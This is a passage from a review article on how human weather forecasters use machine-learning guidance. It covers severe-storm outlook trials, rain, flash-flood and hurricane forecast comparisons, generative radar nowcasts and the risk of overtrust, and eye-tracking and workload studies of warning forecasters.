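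Each afternoon both groups drew probability maps, called outlooks, for tornadoes, wind and hail. The outlooks covered two separate hours, and participants updated them when newer WoFS forecasts arrived. Flora and colleagues compared the final maps with official storm reports, counting a report within about 39 km of a point as a hit.

Their main score treats an outlook as a yes-or-no forecast at each probability level in turn. At a high level the "yes" area is small and misses many reports, and at a low level it is large and contains many false alarms. The score combines the results for all the levels, from the highest to the lowest:

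Area under the performance curve = Σ (PODₖ − PODₖ₋₁) × SRₖ

PODₖ is the probability of detection at level k, and SRₖ is the success ratio, which is one minus the false alarm ratio. A perfect set of outlooks would score 1. Correct forecasts of quiet weather, which made Finley's tornado forecasts look so good, do not raise the score.

Weather Service forecasters who had machine-learning guidance scored 20–25% higher for hail and wind than those without it, and over 50% higher for tornadoes. The evidence for the tornado figure is by far the weakest, because the forecast areas had only 70 tornado reports during the trial, compared with 815 for wind. Every group also scored poorly on tornadoes, so a large percentage gain may be small in absolute terms. The forecasters with guidance also issued the most reliable probabilities for all three hazards.

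Participants also rated the previous day's outlooks from 1 to 5. They gave the Weather Service forecasters' outlooks higher ratings when those forecasters had used machine learning, and the difference was statistically significant. Flora and colleagues report no significance test for the performance scores.

The other participants' averaged outlooks, made with machine-learning guidance, did about as well as the professional forecasters' outlooks made without it, or better. Averaging several people's maps tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so this doesn't show that one researcher with the guidance can match one forecaster. Flora and colleagues also suspect that the professionals would have done better with more experience of WoFS.

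### How the guidance changed the outlooks

The guidance sometimes led forecasters to widen an outlook and sometimes to narrow it. On 3 May, forecasters who had the machine-learning guidance drew an area for severe wind nearly ten times as large as those without it did. The guidance had highlighted north-west Ohio, where the raw WoFS output showed only weak winds, and the larger area matched the reports well. On 26 May, the forecasters without the guidance drew an area six times as large as the others did. One forecaster with the guidance picked out a small area that fitted the reports closely.

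When the forecasters with machine-learning guidance did poorly, those without it did poorly too. This is weak evidence against overtrust, because if following the guidance had often made good forecasts worse, there should have been days when only its users did poorly. But both groups and the machine-learning models relied on WoFS, so a bad WoFS forecast could have misled everyone at once.

Before they knew the outcome, the group with the better outlooks reported about the same confidence as the other group, with no significant difference for any hazard. Many participants said they used the machine learning to refine a forecast, for example by moving a contour or raising a probability. They felt able to issue higher probabilities when the machine learning agreed with what they expected, and lost confidence when it didn't.

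People with machine-learning guidance also reported looking at more WoFS products, often 11 or more, while the other group often looked at ten or fewer. Some of the machine-learning group's advantage may therefore have come from studying the weather more thoroughly. Flora and colleagues cite an earlier WoFS study that found no significant link between the number of products people viewed and the quality of their forecasts. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

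### How much weight the trial can bear

Both groups used the same website, and the control group was trusted not to open the machine-learning pages, with frequent reminders from facilitators. If some people looked anyway, the two groups would have become more alike, and the measured benefit would be smaller than the true one. The measured benefit could also be too large, because facilitators began each session of the machine-learning group with an overview of both WoFS and the new products, and the paper mentions no such overview for the control group. A few minutes' help with WoFS might have improved some outlooks even without the new products.

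The volunteers were probably keener on new tools than the average forecaster. Flora and colleagues acknowledge that some, especially the less experienced, may have overtrusted the guidance. A higher average score doesn't rule this out, because someone who follows good guidance too readily can still gain from it overall. The trial did not record what each volunteer would have drawn before seeing the guidance, so it can't show whether they followed it sensibly or trusted it too much.

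The wind results have a further weakness, because the models learned from the same kind of storm reports that the researchers used to score them. These reports are inconsistent. In wooded country, for example, winds below the severe threshold can bring down trees and produce a report. Flora and colleagues suggest that the guidance may be partly predicting where people will report wind damage rather than where severe wind will occur.

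An outlook is also easier to produce than a warning in some ways, because it covers a broad area for a fixed hour. The participants in the trial had no telephones to answer and no public waiting for a decision. I think the trial is good evidence that machine-learning guidance can improve experts' forecasts an hour or two ahead, but only indirect evidence about warnings.

High ratings for a model are even weaker evidence that it improves forecasts. StormScope, a model that learns to predict storms directly from observations, received a median score of 8 out of 10 across 111 evaluations in a five-week testbed, according to *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026). Forecasters clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, the fast imitation of WoFS. They were judging the model's output, so the ratings can't show whether StormScope would have improved their own forecasts.

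### What people added to rain forecasts

Whether forecasters improve on guidance is an older question, and it affects their jobs. Stuart and colleagues ask how much skill forecasters must add to justify keeping them in the forecast process, and whether editing an automated forecast still counts as forecasting.

Whether forecasters improve on the guidance depends heavily on which guidance they are compared with. At the Weather Prediction Center, which makes national rainfall forecasts for the US, forecasters draw maps of expected rain after studying the models and the latest observations. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues scored how well these maps predicted where at least an inch would fall in 24 hours. Over two decades, the forecasters' critical success index for the first day was 20–40% higher than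 that of the two main American models. Between 2008 and 2012, they also beat the European centre's model by 5–15%.

Part of the forecasters' margin over the models came from timing. They issued their overnight maps three to seven hours after the model runs they were scored against became available, so they could use observations that had arrived since. The models also had consistent errors, such as predicting an inch of rain over too small an area, that a computer can correct automatically.

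Novak and colleagues therefore added a stronger baseline, an automated blend of many models that corrected the rain amounts and adjusted them for mountains. The blend contained no machine learning and was ready an hour before the forecasters' map. In 2012 the forecasters and the blend were statistically similar at one inch and about equal at three inches, the study's stand-in for extreme rain, where one might have expected human expertise to matter most.

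Earlier forecasting contests had shown the same pattern. Baars, Mass and Albright note in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* that averaging MOS forecasts from two or more models had done particularly well against people in these contests. Snellman's forecasters had beaten MOS in the 1970s, but they were competing against the output of a single system.

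### When large changes are right

Novak and colleagues also grouped forecasters' changes by size, though for maximum temperature several days ahead rather than for rain. Small changes to MOS were common and reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. This suggests that forecasters can recognise a bad automated forecast and are right to make a large correction to it.

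The result is less impressive because the forecasters started from MOS, which was not the best guidance available. In a separate comparison from the same year, the automatically corrected European ensemble average was significantly more accurate than the forecasters at five to seven days ahead. Some of the forecasters' large changes to MOS may have corrected errors that better guidance would not have contained.

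Forecasters seemed to learn when to intervene. Their lead over the European rain model nearly doubled in five years, and Novak and colleagues credit a policy of starting from the most skilful guidance and changing it only with high confidence. This explanation is untested and comes from their own experience at the centre. They also expected people to find it harder to add accuracy as automated forecasts improved.

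### Flash-flood outlooks with a learned first guess

A more recent comparison involves machine-learning guidance for flash floods, a hazard closer to warning forecasters' work. In summer 2023, forecasters and researchers met for six weeks, mostly online, to test tools for predicting these floods. Each day a group drew an outlook showing the probability that rain within 25 miles of a point would exceed the amount likely to cause flash flooding. The group had first guesses from Colorado State University's machine-learning models, which use the output of conventional weather models. The Weather Prediction Center was already using versions of this guidance. The outlooks covered the rest of the day and the following night, a much longer period than a nowcast covers.

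Trojniak, Correia and Bartolini's *2023 Flash Flood and Intense Rainfall (FFaIR) Final Report* shows that participants rated the group's outlooks 7.01 out of 10 on average and the best automated version 5.94. But they were rating their own group's work, and the group could take account of rain that had already fallen and flooding already under way. Later information clearly helped, since the best model's average rating was 5.45 when it started from data 12 hours older.

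The objective scores were closer. One measures how often a place that had the event received a higher probability than a place that didn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers counted only rain above the flash-flood threshold, the group and the best automated version both scored about 0.86. When they used a wider set of evidence, including flood reports, the group did better. People were also more reliable than the models at the second-highest risk level, a probability of 40–70%, which the models seldom forecast successfully.

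The comparison was imperfect because the automated outlooks began four hours earlier in the day and so covered some rain that the group did not have to forecast. Even so, the result suggests that when the first guess is good, people add little on ordinary measures but more on dangerous days and where current conditions matter.

An edit can improve a forecast's score without improving the forecast. Participants often agreed that heavy rain could flood streets in Florida, but left the risk off the map because such flooding rarely appears in the official reports. Many liked that one of the automated versions did show it. A forecaster who removed the risk would get a better objective score, although the streets might still flood.

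The experiment continues with a different emphasis. In 2025 it focused on new weather models but also included some machine-learning products, according to the Weather Prediction Center's *Hydrometeorology Testbed (HMT) Experiment Summaries*.

### Hurricane forecasters and a learned model

The most thorough recent comparison of forecasters with a learned model comes from hurricane forecasting. Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed from 12 hours to five days ahead. These forecasts extend much further ahead than warnings do, and forecasters have hours rather than minutes to make them. But the forecasters are making real public forecasts and can see the guidance as they work, and the centre scores both the forecasts and the guidance afterwards.

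In 2025 the centre used AI models in its operations for the first time. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the official forecasts with the average of an ensemble from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's track forecasts for Atlantic storms were slightly better than the official ones from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific they were better from 48 to 120 hours ahead, even though the forecasters had one of their most accurate seasons on record there.

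The official forecast also had less error than the usual blends of models in the Atlantic, so forecasters were still improving on most of their guidance. To do better, they would have needed to know in advance that one new model, DeepMind's, would beat the rest, and it wasn't available for the first storms of the season. This excuse is weaker for 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), using data shared by a former branch chief at the centre, reported that by 6 September DeepMind's track forecasts were again ahead of the official ones across the Atlantic and Pacific areas that the centre compares. The National Weather Service has told the public that its official forecast is the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast", but its own verification contradicts that for hurricane tracks in 2025.

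Forecasters did better on wind speed. Their Atlantic forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and were about level with DeepMind's at other lead times. Their advantage was clearer when a storm strengthened rapidly, by at least 30 knots in a day. For 2023–25, official forecasts detected more of these episodes than the models did and had a higher critical success index. That score covers only storms that strengthened rapidly at some point, so it leaves out false alarms on other storms. A second check also included cases where rapid strengthening was forecast but didn't happen, and official errors in the Atlantic were still lower than the models' at almost every lead time. DeepMind's model joined the centre's operations only in the last of those three years, so these results mainly show that forecasters beat the older guidance.

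Official track forecasts also changed less between issues than all the guidance, including a model blend of similar accuracy. Emergency managers value that steadiness when planning evacuations. A warning forecaster who holds a tornado probability steady through a few noisy radar scans makes a similar trade-off, but that steadiness adds little to an accuracy score.

### Adding the forecaster's words to the machine

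Forecasters might also contribute information that software can use. Hurricane forecasters publish a written discussion with each forecast, explaining the latest observations, the model guidance and their own reasoning. Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, trained models on these texts together with 13 measurements of the storm and its surroundings. For storms in 2022 and 2023, adding the text cut the average error in wind speed forecasts 24 hours ahead by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. The gain remained when they accounted for forecasts of the same storm not being independent.

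This result may reflect more than human judgement, because the discussions also mention aircraft observations and other models, which the 13 measurements don't fully capture. Forecasters also publish the discussions at least three hours after the time of the other data. Azizi and colleagues say the results should not be taken as a test of an operational system. The results do show that the text contains useful information that the numerical inputs lack. At a warning desk, a spotter report or a forecaster's note about bad radar data might also add such information, provided that someone had time to write it down.

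### Overrides in live warnings

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores individual overrides of learned guidance in live storm warnings. Researchers more often compare one model with another. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reviews 73 papers on learned and physics-based forecasts of extremes. Its selection rules required comparisons between models but not a forecaster's involvement.

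The closest evidence comes from other settings. Novak and colleagues scored forecasters' changes by size, but for temperatures days ahead. Harrison removed forecasters' changes from simulated PHI forecasts, with mixed results. The hurricane and flash-flood comparisons score whole forecasts, so they average a forecaster's good and bad changes together. None of these studies scored forecasters without guidance, the guidance alone and the same forecasters with guidance on the same storms, so they can't show that the combination is better than either part.

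Live warnings are especially hard to study because they usually have no automated draft to compare with the forecaster's polygon, whereas researchers can compare a hurricane forecaster's track with the model's. They could match archived warnings with ProbSevere's probabilities at the time, as Holiday and colleagues did with TORP, but this alone would not show whether the forecaster had looked at the probability before deciding.

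## What forecasters see in realistic rain nowcasts

Most of the guidance in those trials reached forecasters as a number or a map of probabilities. The newest rain nowcasts look like radar images of rain that has not fallen yet, with sharp storm cells. Forecasters who have compared them with older nowcasts strongly prefer the new ones, but that doesn't show that forecasters make better decisions with them.

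### Why early networks blurred

Developers of early deep-learning nowcasts usually trained a network to minimise its average error, measured at each grid square. When a storm could develop in different ways, this training favours a forecast in between.

Suppose that in an hour a storm is equally likely to be over town A or town B, and will bring 40 mm of rain an hour to the town it hits. A forecast of 20 mm an hour for both towns will be wrong by 20 at each, so its squared error is 20² + 20² = 800. A forecast of 40 for one town and nothing for the other is perfect half the time. The other half, its squared error is 40² + 40² = 3,200, so its average is 1,600. The first, blurred forecast has half the average squared error, even though moderate rain at both towns can't happen. If the office warns at 30 mm an hour, the blurred forecast wouldn't trigger a warning for either town.

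*Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues, 2021) measured this blurring on UK radar data with 1 km grid squares. In forecasts 90 minutes ahead, one network showed no useful detail finer than 32 km, and another showed none finer than 16 km. Both still located rain better than a conventional extrapolation method did, so the blur did not mean the forecasts were bad overall.

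### How generative models stay sharp

Each sample from a generative model is one possible future. In the example, a single sample would show 40 mm an hour at one town and nothing at the other, so it would not reveal the risk to the second town. In a large set, about half the samples would put the storm over A and half over B, which gives each town a 50% chance of the storm.

Ravuri and colleagues, at DeepMind and the Met Office, built such a model, DGMR. It takes in the last 20 minutes of radar and a set of random numbers, and produces 18 images covering the next 90 minutes. Different random numbers give a different forecast. During training, two other networks learn to tell real radar from DGMR's output, one from single images and the other from sequences. Blurred images are easy to spot as fakes, so the training makes DGMR less likely to produce them.

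Another part of the training compares the average of several samples with the rain the radar later recorded. Because the comparison uses only the average, each sample can stay sharp. Without this comparison, DGMR was only about as accurate as assuming the rain would not move. Realistic images and accurate positions therefore come largely from different parts of the training, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

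*Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that splits the forecast between two networks. One moves the rain and changes its intensity at a scale of about 20 km. The other, a generative network, then adds detail at 1–2 km, so the smallest features on the screen depend partly on a random draw. StormScope, which forecasters rated highly in a testbed, uses diffusion, a newer method that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a storm pattern remains.

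### Two rankings by forecasters

Ravuri and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both asked working meteorologists to rank their model against its rivals.

| | DGMR (2021) | NowcastNet (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56 Met Office meteorologists | 62 senior meteorologists from across China |
| Cases per expert | 20, half with medium and half with heavy rain | 15 extreme-rain events |
| Rivals | PySTEPS, axial attention | pySTEPS, PredRNN, DGMR |
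| Question | Rank by accuracy and value | Rank by forecasting value |
| Blinding | Names hidden, order shuffled | Names hidden, order shuffled |
| First places, outcome shown | 89% (medium rain), 90% (heavy rain) | 75.8% (US events), 67.2% (Chinese events) |
| First places, outcome hidden | Not tested | 71.9% (US events), 64.4% (Chinese events) |

PySTEPS carries existing rain forward and adds random variations. The axial attention network estimates the chance of each rain rate separately for each grid square. Participants in the Met Office study saw the most likely rate in each square, and some described the result as "blocky" and "unrealistic". The China Meteorological Administration uses a network called PredRNN in its operations.

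In the Met Office study, participants saw the radar at the start, one prediction from each method, and what the radar showed 30, 60 and 90 minutes later. All of them also ranked the methods on three difficult cases that the chief meteorologist had picked. In one case 93% ranked DGMR first, and in each of the other two 73% did. Hiding the methods' names probably gave limited protection against bias, because the predictions looked so different that a participant could have learned to recognise each method within a few cases.

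The Chinese study used a website where participants could replay and pause each forecast. Zhang and colleagues had retrained DGMR on their own data to forecast three hours ahead, twice its original range, so its poorer result doesn't show that the original model was worse over 90 minutes.

Hiding the outcome made the Chinese test more like real forecasting, and NowcastNet's share of first places fell by only about three or four percentage points. Forecasters may be able to tell in advance which nowcast will be best. But someone who recognised NowcastNet by its style and always chose it would also do well, since it was the favourite in about three-quarters of the US cases when the outcome was visible. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to count how often forecasters predicted the cases where NowcastNet turned out worse.

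### Preference is not decision quality

Neither study had forecasters issue warnings under time pressure. Ravuri and colleagues claimed too much when they described their ranking as a direct assessment of decision-making value. A forecaster might rank DGMR first in all 20 cases and still issue the same warnings with any of the three methods. Ranking first also doesn't mean a nowcast is good enough to act on. Participants who preferred another method said DGMR lost the intensity of heavy rain by 90 minutes and had difficulty with isolated showers. Either fault could shorten the lead time of a flash flood warning.

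Ravuri and colleagues also calculated that DGMR's probabilities had the highest economic value for several rainfall totals. This is better evidence about decisions than a ranking, but it comes from a simple mathematical model of a user, not from people deciding whether to warn.

The three methods were much closer in accuracy than in the experts' rankings, and performed similarly on a standard score for probability forecasts for single grid squares. Ravuri and colleagues concluded that such scores miss much of what makes a nowcast useful. DGMR did clearly better than the axial attention network when the researchers scored rain over larger areas, which matter more for flooding than any one square kilometre. So although the experts may have been rewarding appearance, that can't be the whole explanation for their rankings.

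The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Both studies used events that stood out for heavy rain. Suppose a model predicts heavy rain on 20 afternoons out of 100, and heavy rain falls on nine of those 20 and on one other. A test on only the ten afternoons with heavy rain would show nine successes and one miss, but none of the 11 false alarms.

*How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the effect with a diffusion model that predicts radar images over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead from satellite data. The model seemed to predict too little rain on test cases chosen to include more rain, but it predicted too much light rain on a representative sample. Metzl and colleagues point out a similar contradiction in DGMR's published results, where a chart corrected for the choice of cases shows DGMR predicting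 too much rain and an uncorrected chart shows it predicting too little.

They studied scores, but expert rankings of selected storms are open to the same bias. The bias matters especially for overtrust, because a forecaster is most likely to warn needlessly when the nowcast shows a convincing storm that never forms.

### What later comparisons found

Meteorologists have since ranked another model above NowcastNet. In *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 160 Chinese meteorologists to compare their model, which uses radar data from many heights, with NowcastNet, pySTEPS and a network named SimVP. The meteorologists ranked Nowcast3D first 57% of the time in 13 cases with the outcome shown and 51% of the time in ten cases with it hidden. The two sets of cases differed, so the drop may have little to do with hiding the outcome. The share of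 first places also depends on the other models in the ranking, so DGMR's 89% can't be compared with Nowcast3D's 57%.

Chen and colleagues describe a sharp forecast that was wrong. On 28 July 2025, a storm system brought extreme rain to Beijing, where 32 people reportedly died. NowcastNet preserved the intensity and crisp edges of the radar echoes fairly well, but it made large errors in their position and missed how one dangerous cell developed. The pySTEPS extrapolation was also sharp but misplaced.

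*Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* compares StormScope with NowcastNet, and again the model that produced more realistic storms did not always score higher. In selected extreme cases, NowcastNet broke storms into fragments, while StormScope kept their structure. Half an hour before a tornado near the Nebraska–Iowa border in April 2025, only StormScope's forecast had a pattern suggesting a supercell. Yet over 929 forecasts, NowcastNet had a slightly higher critical success index for moderate and heavy rain. StormScope was better for the most intense echoes during the first 100 minutes.

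The gap between how realistic a nowcast looks and how accurate it is grows with lead time. StormScope's individual forecasts are still sharp two hours ahead, but they predict at most about 10% of the strongest echoes, even with a generous allowance for position errors.

*FreCast* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on three radar datasets. The model DiffCast scored best on visual similarity to real radar images, but it generally predicted rain events less accurately than the paper's own model. The researchers have an interest in this conclusion because they developed the competing model, but it fits the other results.

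### Does realism invite overtrust?

Blur gives forecasters a rough indication of a nowcast's uncertainty, because storm cells fade into a smear as the forecast extends further ahead. A generative nowcast lacks this cue. Its image for 90 minutes ahead can look as definite as the latest radar scan, although it shows only one possible future. In the earlier example, a forecaster who saw a single sample with heavy rain over town A might warn A but not B, even though both towns face the same risk.

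This could plausibly lead to automation bias, but there are reasons to doubt that the effect is strong. Ravuri and colleagues write that the meteorologists "were not swayed by the visual realism". In interviews after the ranking, ten of them explained their choices by the location, extent, motion and intensity of the rain. But they had made those choices with the outcome on the screen, so they could see at once if a realistic storm was in the wrong place. People can also be unaware of what influenced them. The interviews show that forecasters cared about accuracy, but not how they would treat a realistic nowcast before knowing what happened.

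Experience may protect forecasters from trusting a nowcast just because it looks realistic. Extrapolation nowcasts have always looked like radar images, and forecasters have learned to doubt them when storms are growing or decaying quickly. That habit may not carry over to generative nowcasts, which do predict growth and decay, sometimes wrongly, so forecasters would need to learn a new set of typical errors.

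Realistic detail can also be useful evidence. When a nowcast shows scattered cells joining into a line, a forecaster can learn something about the coming threat that a blurred nowcast would hide, even if the line is 20 km out of place. It might then be reasonable to rely on the predicted type of storm but not on its exact position.

Looking at several samples should reveal some of the uncertainty, though how to display them is a separate problem. The samples may also be too alike. An early version of the DGMR paper, *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (2021), reported that the model's samples varied too little compared with those from PySTEPS. The published version describes an adjustment that largely corrected this, but the meteorologists ranked forecasts made without it. StormScope's samples also vary too little at longer ranges. If 18 of 20 samples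 put the storm over town A when the true chance is 50%, a forecaster who checks all 20 will still be overconfident.

The hypothesis that realism causes overtrust remains untested. The closest recent evaluations, the Nowcast3D ranking and the StormScope ratings, measured forecasters' opinions of the forecasts, not whether realistic images led them to follow wrong forecasts. The preference for the detailed GFS maps in the 2024 testbed is weak evidence at best, because those forecasts were for a week ahead and familiarity could explain the preference.

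A direct test of whether realism causes overtrust would show some forecasters one sharp sample and others the blurred average of the same set of samples, for the same storms. Forecasters would record a first judgement, see the nowcast, and then decide under time pressure whether and where to warn. The cases would have to include storms that the sample misplaced and storms that it predicted but that never formed. If realism causes overtrust, forecasters who saw the sharp sample should follow the nowcast more often in those cases than those who saw the average. They might still issue better warnings overall if the sharp sample helped them enough when it was right.

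## Attention and workload under time pressure

A forecaster weighing a nowcast for one storm usually has several other storms to watch. Supporters of automated first drafts assume that software will free the forecaster to study the dangerous storms. Defenders of radar interpretation fear that a busy forecaster will stop reading the radar and rely on the software's number instead. Researchers have examined parts of both ideas, mostly in simulations, by recording where forecasters look and asking them how hard they are working.

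### What an eye tracker records

When people look at a screen, their eyes rest on one spot for a fraction of a second, called a fixation, and then jump to the next. An eye tracker below the monitor shines infrared light at the face and films the pupil and the reflection off the cornea. Software uses the two to calculate where the person is looking. Wilson, Heinselman and Kang (2018), in *Comparing Forecaster Eye Movements during the Warning Decision Process*, sampled forecasters' gaze 300 times a second and counted a pause as a fixation if it lasted at least 60 milliseconds. Their equipment could locate each fixation to within about 4 mm on the screen.

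Researchers usually divide the screen into areas, such as one panel for the strength of the radar echoes and another for wind velocity. They then work out three things:

- The fixation count is the number of times the eyes rest on a panel. A high count suggests that the panel was noticeable or important to the person.
- Dwell time is the total time the eyes rest there, or the fixation count multiplied by the average length of a fixation. A forecaster who fixates on the velocity panel 128 times for 0.4 seconds each has a dwell time of about 51 seconds.
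- The scan path is the sequence of fixations and jumps. Software can compare two forecasters' paths by their shape, length, direction and position, and by how long the fixations last.

None of these measures shows what a forecaster was thinking. A long fixation can mean that the information was interesting or that it was hard to make out. Forecasters can also look at one storm while thinking about another. It can even be unclear what they were looking at, because they constantly switch a panel between heights. A forecaster who glances at the echo-strength panel might be checking rain near the ground or looking for hail at 20,000 feet.

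For this reason, Wilson and colleagues also showed forecasters a video of their own screens and asked them to recall what they had been seeing, thinking and doing. They had tried combining eye tracking with this kind of recall on a single forecaster in *Exploring Applications of Eye Tracking in Operational Meteorology Research* (2016), and his eye movements were consistent with his account of the event.

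### How researchers rate workload

The usual questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. A low performance score means that the person felt successful. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of the six and choose which of each pair contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item is its weight:

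Workload = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

If a forecaster rates mental demand at 80 and chooses it in all five pairs that include it, mental demand adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to the total.

Filling in this questionnaire every few minutes would disrupt the work. A quicker method, instantaneous self-assessment, asks for a single rating from 1 (underused) through 3 (comfortable) to 5 (excessive, with some tasks left undone). The main weather study to use it, *Forecaster Performance and Workload* by Wilson, Heinselman and colleagues, collected a rating for each five minutes of an event, but only while forecasters watched the replay, so they were rating from memory and already knew how the event had ended.

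Both methods measure how hard the work felt, which may not reflect how well someone did it. A forecaster who overlooks a storm has less to do and may truthfully report a light workload.

### Radar data every minute

Radars in the US network take four to six minutes to scan the sky at every height. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically and can cover a quarter of the sky in about a minute. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers at the National Severe Storms Laboratory ran experiments to find out whether forecasters could use the extra data. The experiments tested faster radar, not machine-learning guidance, but they are the best evidence on whether more data overwhelms forecasters as they issue warnings.

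Heinselman and LaDue's *Supercell Storm Evolution Observed by Forecasters Using PAR Data* summarises a 2010 experiment in which six pairs of forecasters worked through a replay of two supercells from August 2007. Only the northern storm had produced a tornado, which was weak. Three pairs received new radar data every 43 seconds and the other three every 4.5 minutes. The pairs with faster data warned of the tornado 11–18 minutes before it formed. The other pairs' warnings ranged from 6 minutes before it formed to 1.6 minutes after.

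The fast data also led to more false alarms. Two of the three pairs who had it issued a tornado warning for the southern storm, and none of the other pairs did. One likely reason is that the fast scans showed brief peaks in rotation that the slower ones did not, so a warning seemed justified more often.

With only six pairs, chance could explain some of this. If update speed made no difference, the three fast pairs would still have the three longest lead times one time in 20, and both false alarms would fall among the fast pairs one time in five. The evidence that faster updates increase false alarms is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they lengthen lead times.

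The researchers followed this up in 2012 with 12 forecasters working alone on four cases, two with tornadoes and two without. The average lead time was 20.1 minutes, compared with a national average of about 12 minutes for weak tornadoes. But all 12 forecasters had one-minute data, so there was no group with slower updates for comparison. Eleven of them issued a tornado warning in at least one case without a tornado.

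Some of the long lead times had little to do with new radar scans. In one case, ten of the 12 forecasters issued a tornado warning within the first few minutes. Seven of those ten based it mainly on the surrounding air and the storm's history, which they knew from a weather briefing and about 20 minutes of earlier radar data. The rotation then weakened on radar, but a tornado formed about half an hour into the case, and eight of the 12 had 25–29 minutes of lead time.

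### Thirty forecasters at three speeds

The 2015 experiment was larger and better designed. Wilson and colleagues recruited 30 Weather Service forecasters from 25 offices in the Great Plains, with 1 to 27 years of experience. Each worked alone through nine replayed events of about half an hour to just over an hour. Three events had tornadoes, three had only hail or wind, and three were meant to prompt false alarms. The researchers randomly divided the forecasters into three groups of ten and rotated the update speeds, so every group used each speed but on different events.

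| | 1-minute updates | 2-minute updates | 5-minute updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead time, all events | 17 min | 14.5 min | 13.6 min |
| Median lead time, first report of each event, two events left out | 14.5 min | 10.5 min | 5.5 min |
| Probability of detection, tornado warnings | 78% | 74% | 62% |
| False alarm ratio, tornado warnings | 29% | 45% | 44% |
| Forecasters who issued a tornado warning for supercells that produced none | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

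Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant (p = 0.001, compared with p = 0.17 for the first row). However, the researchers left two events out of that test because speed had seemed to make little difference in them, and choosing events after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The effect also varied widely between events. For a weak tornado in a cluster of supercells, eight of the ten forecasters with one-minute data warned in time, compared with one of the ten with five-minute data. For a tornado that lasted one minute within a line of storms, faster updates hardly mattered, because only two of the 30 forecasters gave any lead time. The false-alarm results were the reverse of those from 2010, and the larger sample makes them more credible.

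Forecasters felt that faster data meant more work, but seldom too much. In the six events without tornadoes, the group with five-minute data always had a median workload rating of 2 (relaxed), while the group with one-minute data had a median of 3 (comfortable) in three of them. In the tornado events, the median was 3 at every update speed.

Workload was sometimes well above the average. Forecasters rated it 4 or 5, where 5 means overloaded, on 183 occasions, about twice as often with one-minute data as with either of the slower speeds. The most common reason was the storms themselves, followed by the work of issuing warnings. Of the 26 ratings of 5, 16 came from forecasters using one-minute data. In one hail and wind event, where new scans arrived every 32–40 seconds, some forecasters could not examine one scan closely before the next came in. Software problems caused five of the seven ratings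 of 5 from forecasters with the slowest data.

These ratings probably understate the load at a real desk. The forecasters had no colleagues to talk to and fewer radar products than usual. The researchers also discarded 24 incomplete ratings, more than half of them from tornado events, which were the most demanding. Short simulations also cannot show how people cope late in a long shift. *Forecaster Warning Decision Making with Rapidly-Updating Radar Data* (Wilson, 2017) describes focus groups on bringing such radar into real offices, which covered fatigue and staffing among other subjects.

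Even so, most forecasters in the experiment handled five times the usual number of scans without help from an algorithm, and some issued better warnings. This suggests that more radar data need not make forecasters rely on automation. But they were watching only a quarter of the sky, and usually only a few storms. Extra scans of the same storm may be easier to handle than extra storms, because each scan updates a picture the forecaster already has.

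### Where forecasters looked

The same 30 forecasters also worked through a separate one-hour hail and wind case while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Half received radar data every minute and half every five minutes. Wilson and colleagues obtained usable recordings from 12 people in each group. The display had panels showing the echo strength and velocity of two storms and a window for drawing warnings, but no guidance.

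Both groups divided their attention in much the same way. In the first five minutes, forecasters with slow data fixated on the echo-strength panel an average of 401 times and on the velocity panel 128 times, compared with 377 and 119 for those with fast data. *Eye-Tracking Applications to Assess Impacts of Phased Array Radar Data*, an early analysis of the same recordings by Bowden, Heinselman and Kang, found that forecasters with fast data tended to fixate longer on the velocity panel, which suggested that they put more mental effort into it. Over the whole hour, though, the difference was not statistically significant.

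The later paper reports one significant difference of this kind. In the two minutes before a second warning on one of the storms, fixations on the velocity panel averaged 452 milliseconds with fast data and 372 with slow data (p = 0.013). But the researchers made this comparison for several parts of the screen at nine points in the event, so at least one result like this would probably occur by chance.

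Scan paths differed more, mainly because of individual habits and software trouble. One forecaster clicked icons where the others used the keyboard. Another ignored the velocity panel before a warning because he was looking only for hail high in the storm. A third kept glancing back and forth because the outline he was drawing "kept snapping around". Any comparison of gaze with and without guidance will have to allow for such differences, ideally by testing the same forecasters both ways.

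The choice of event may have hidden an effect of speed. The storms moved slowly and hail was the main threat throughout, so forecasters had little reason to change where they looked. The groups might have differed if a storm had suddenly begun to rotate.

### Automated polygons on and off

In *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020) tested whether adding an automated product to the screen would improve forecasters' situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Eighteen forecasters with an average of 19 years' experience replayed flash floods from 2015 in New Jersey, Indiana and Kentucky. They worked half of each event with the automation and half without it.

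The screen had four panels:

- radar echoes, which all forecasters know well
- the ratio of estimated rainfall to the amount likely to cause flash flooding
- how rare the rainfall was, in years
- simulated flow in streams, the least familiar of the four

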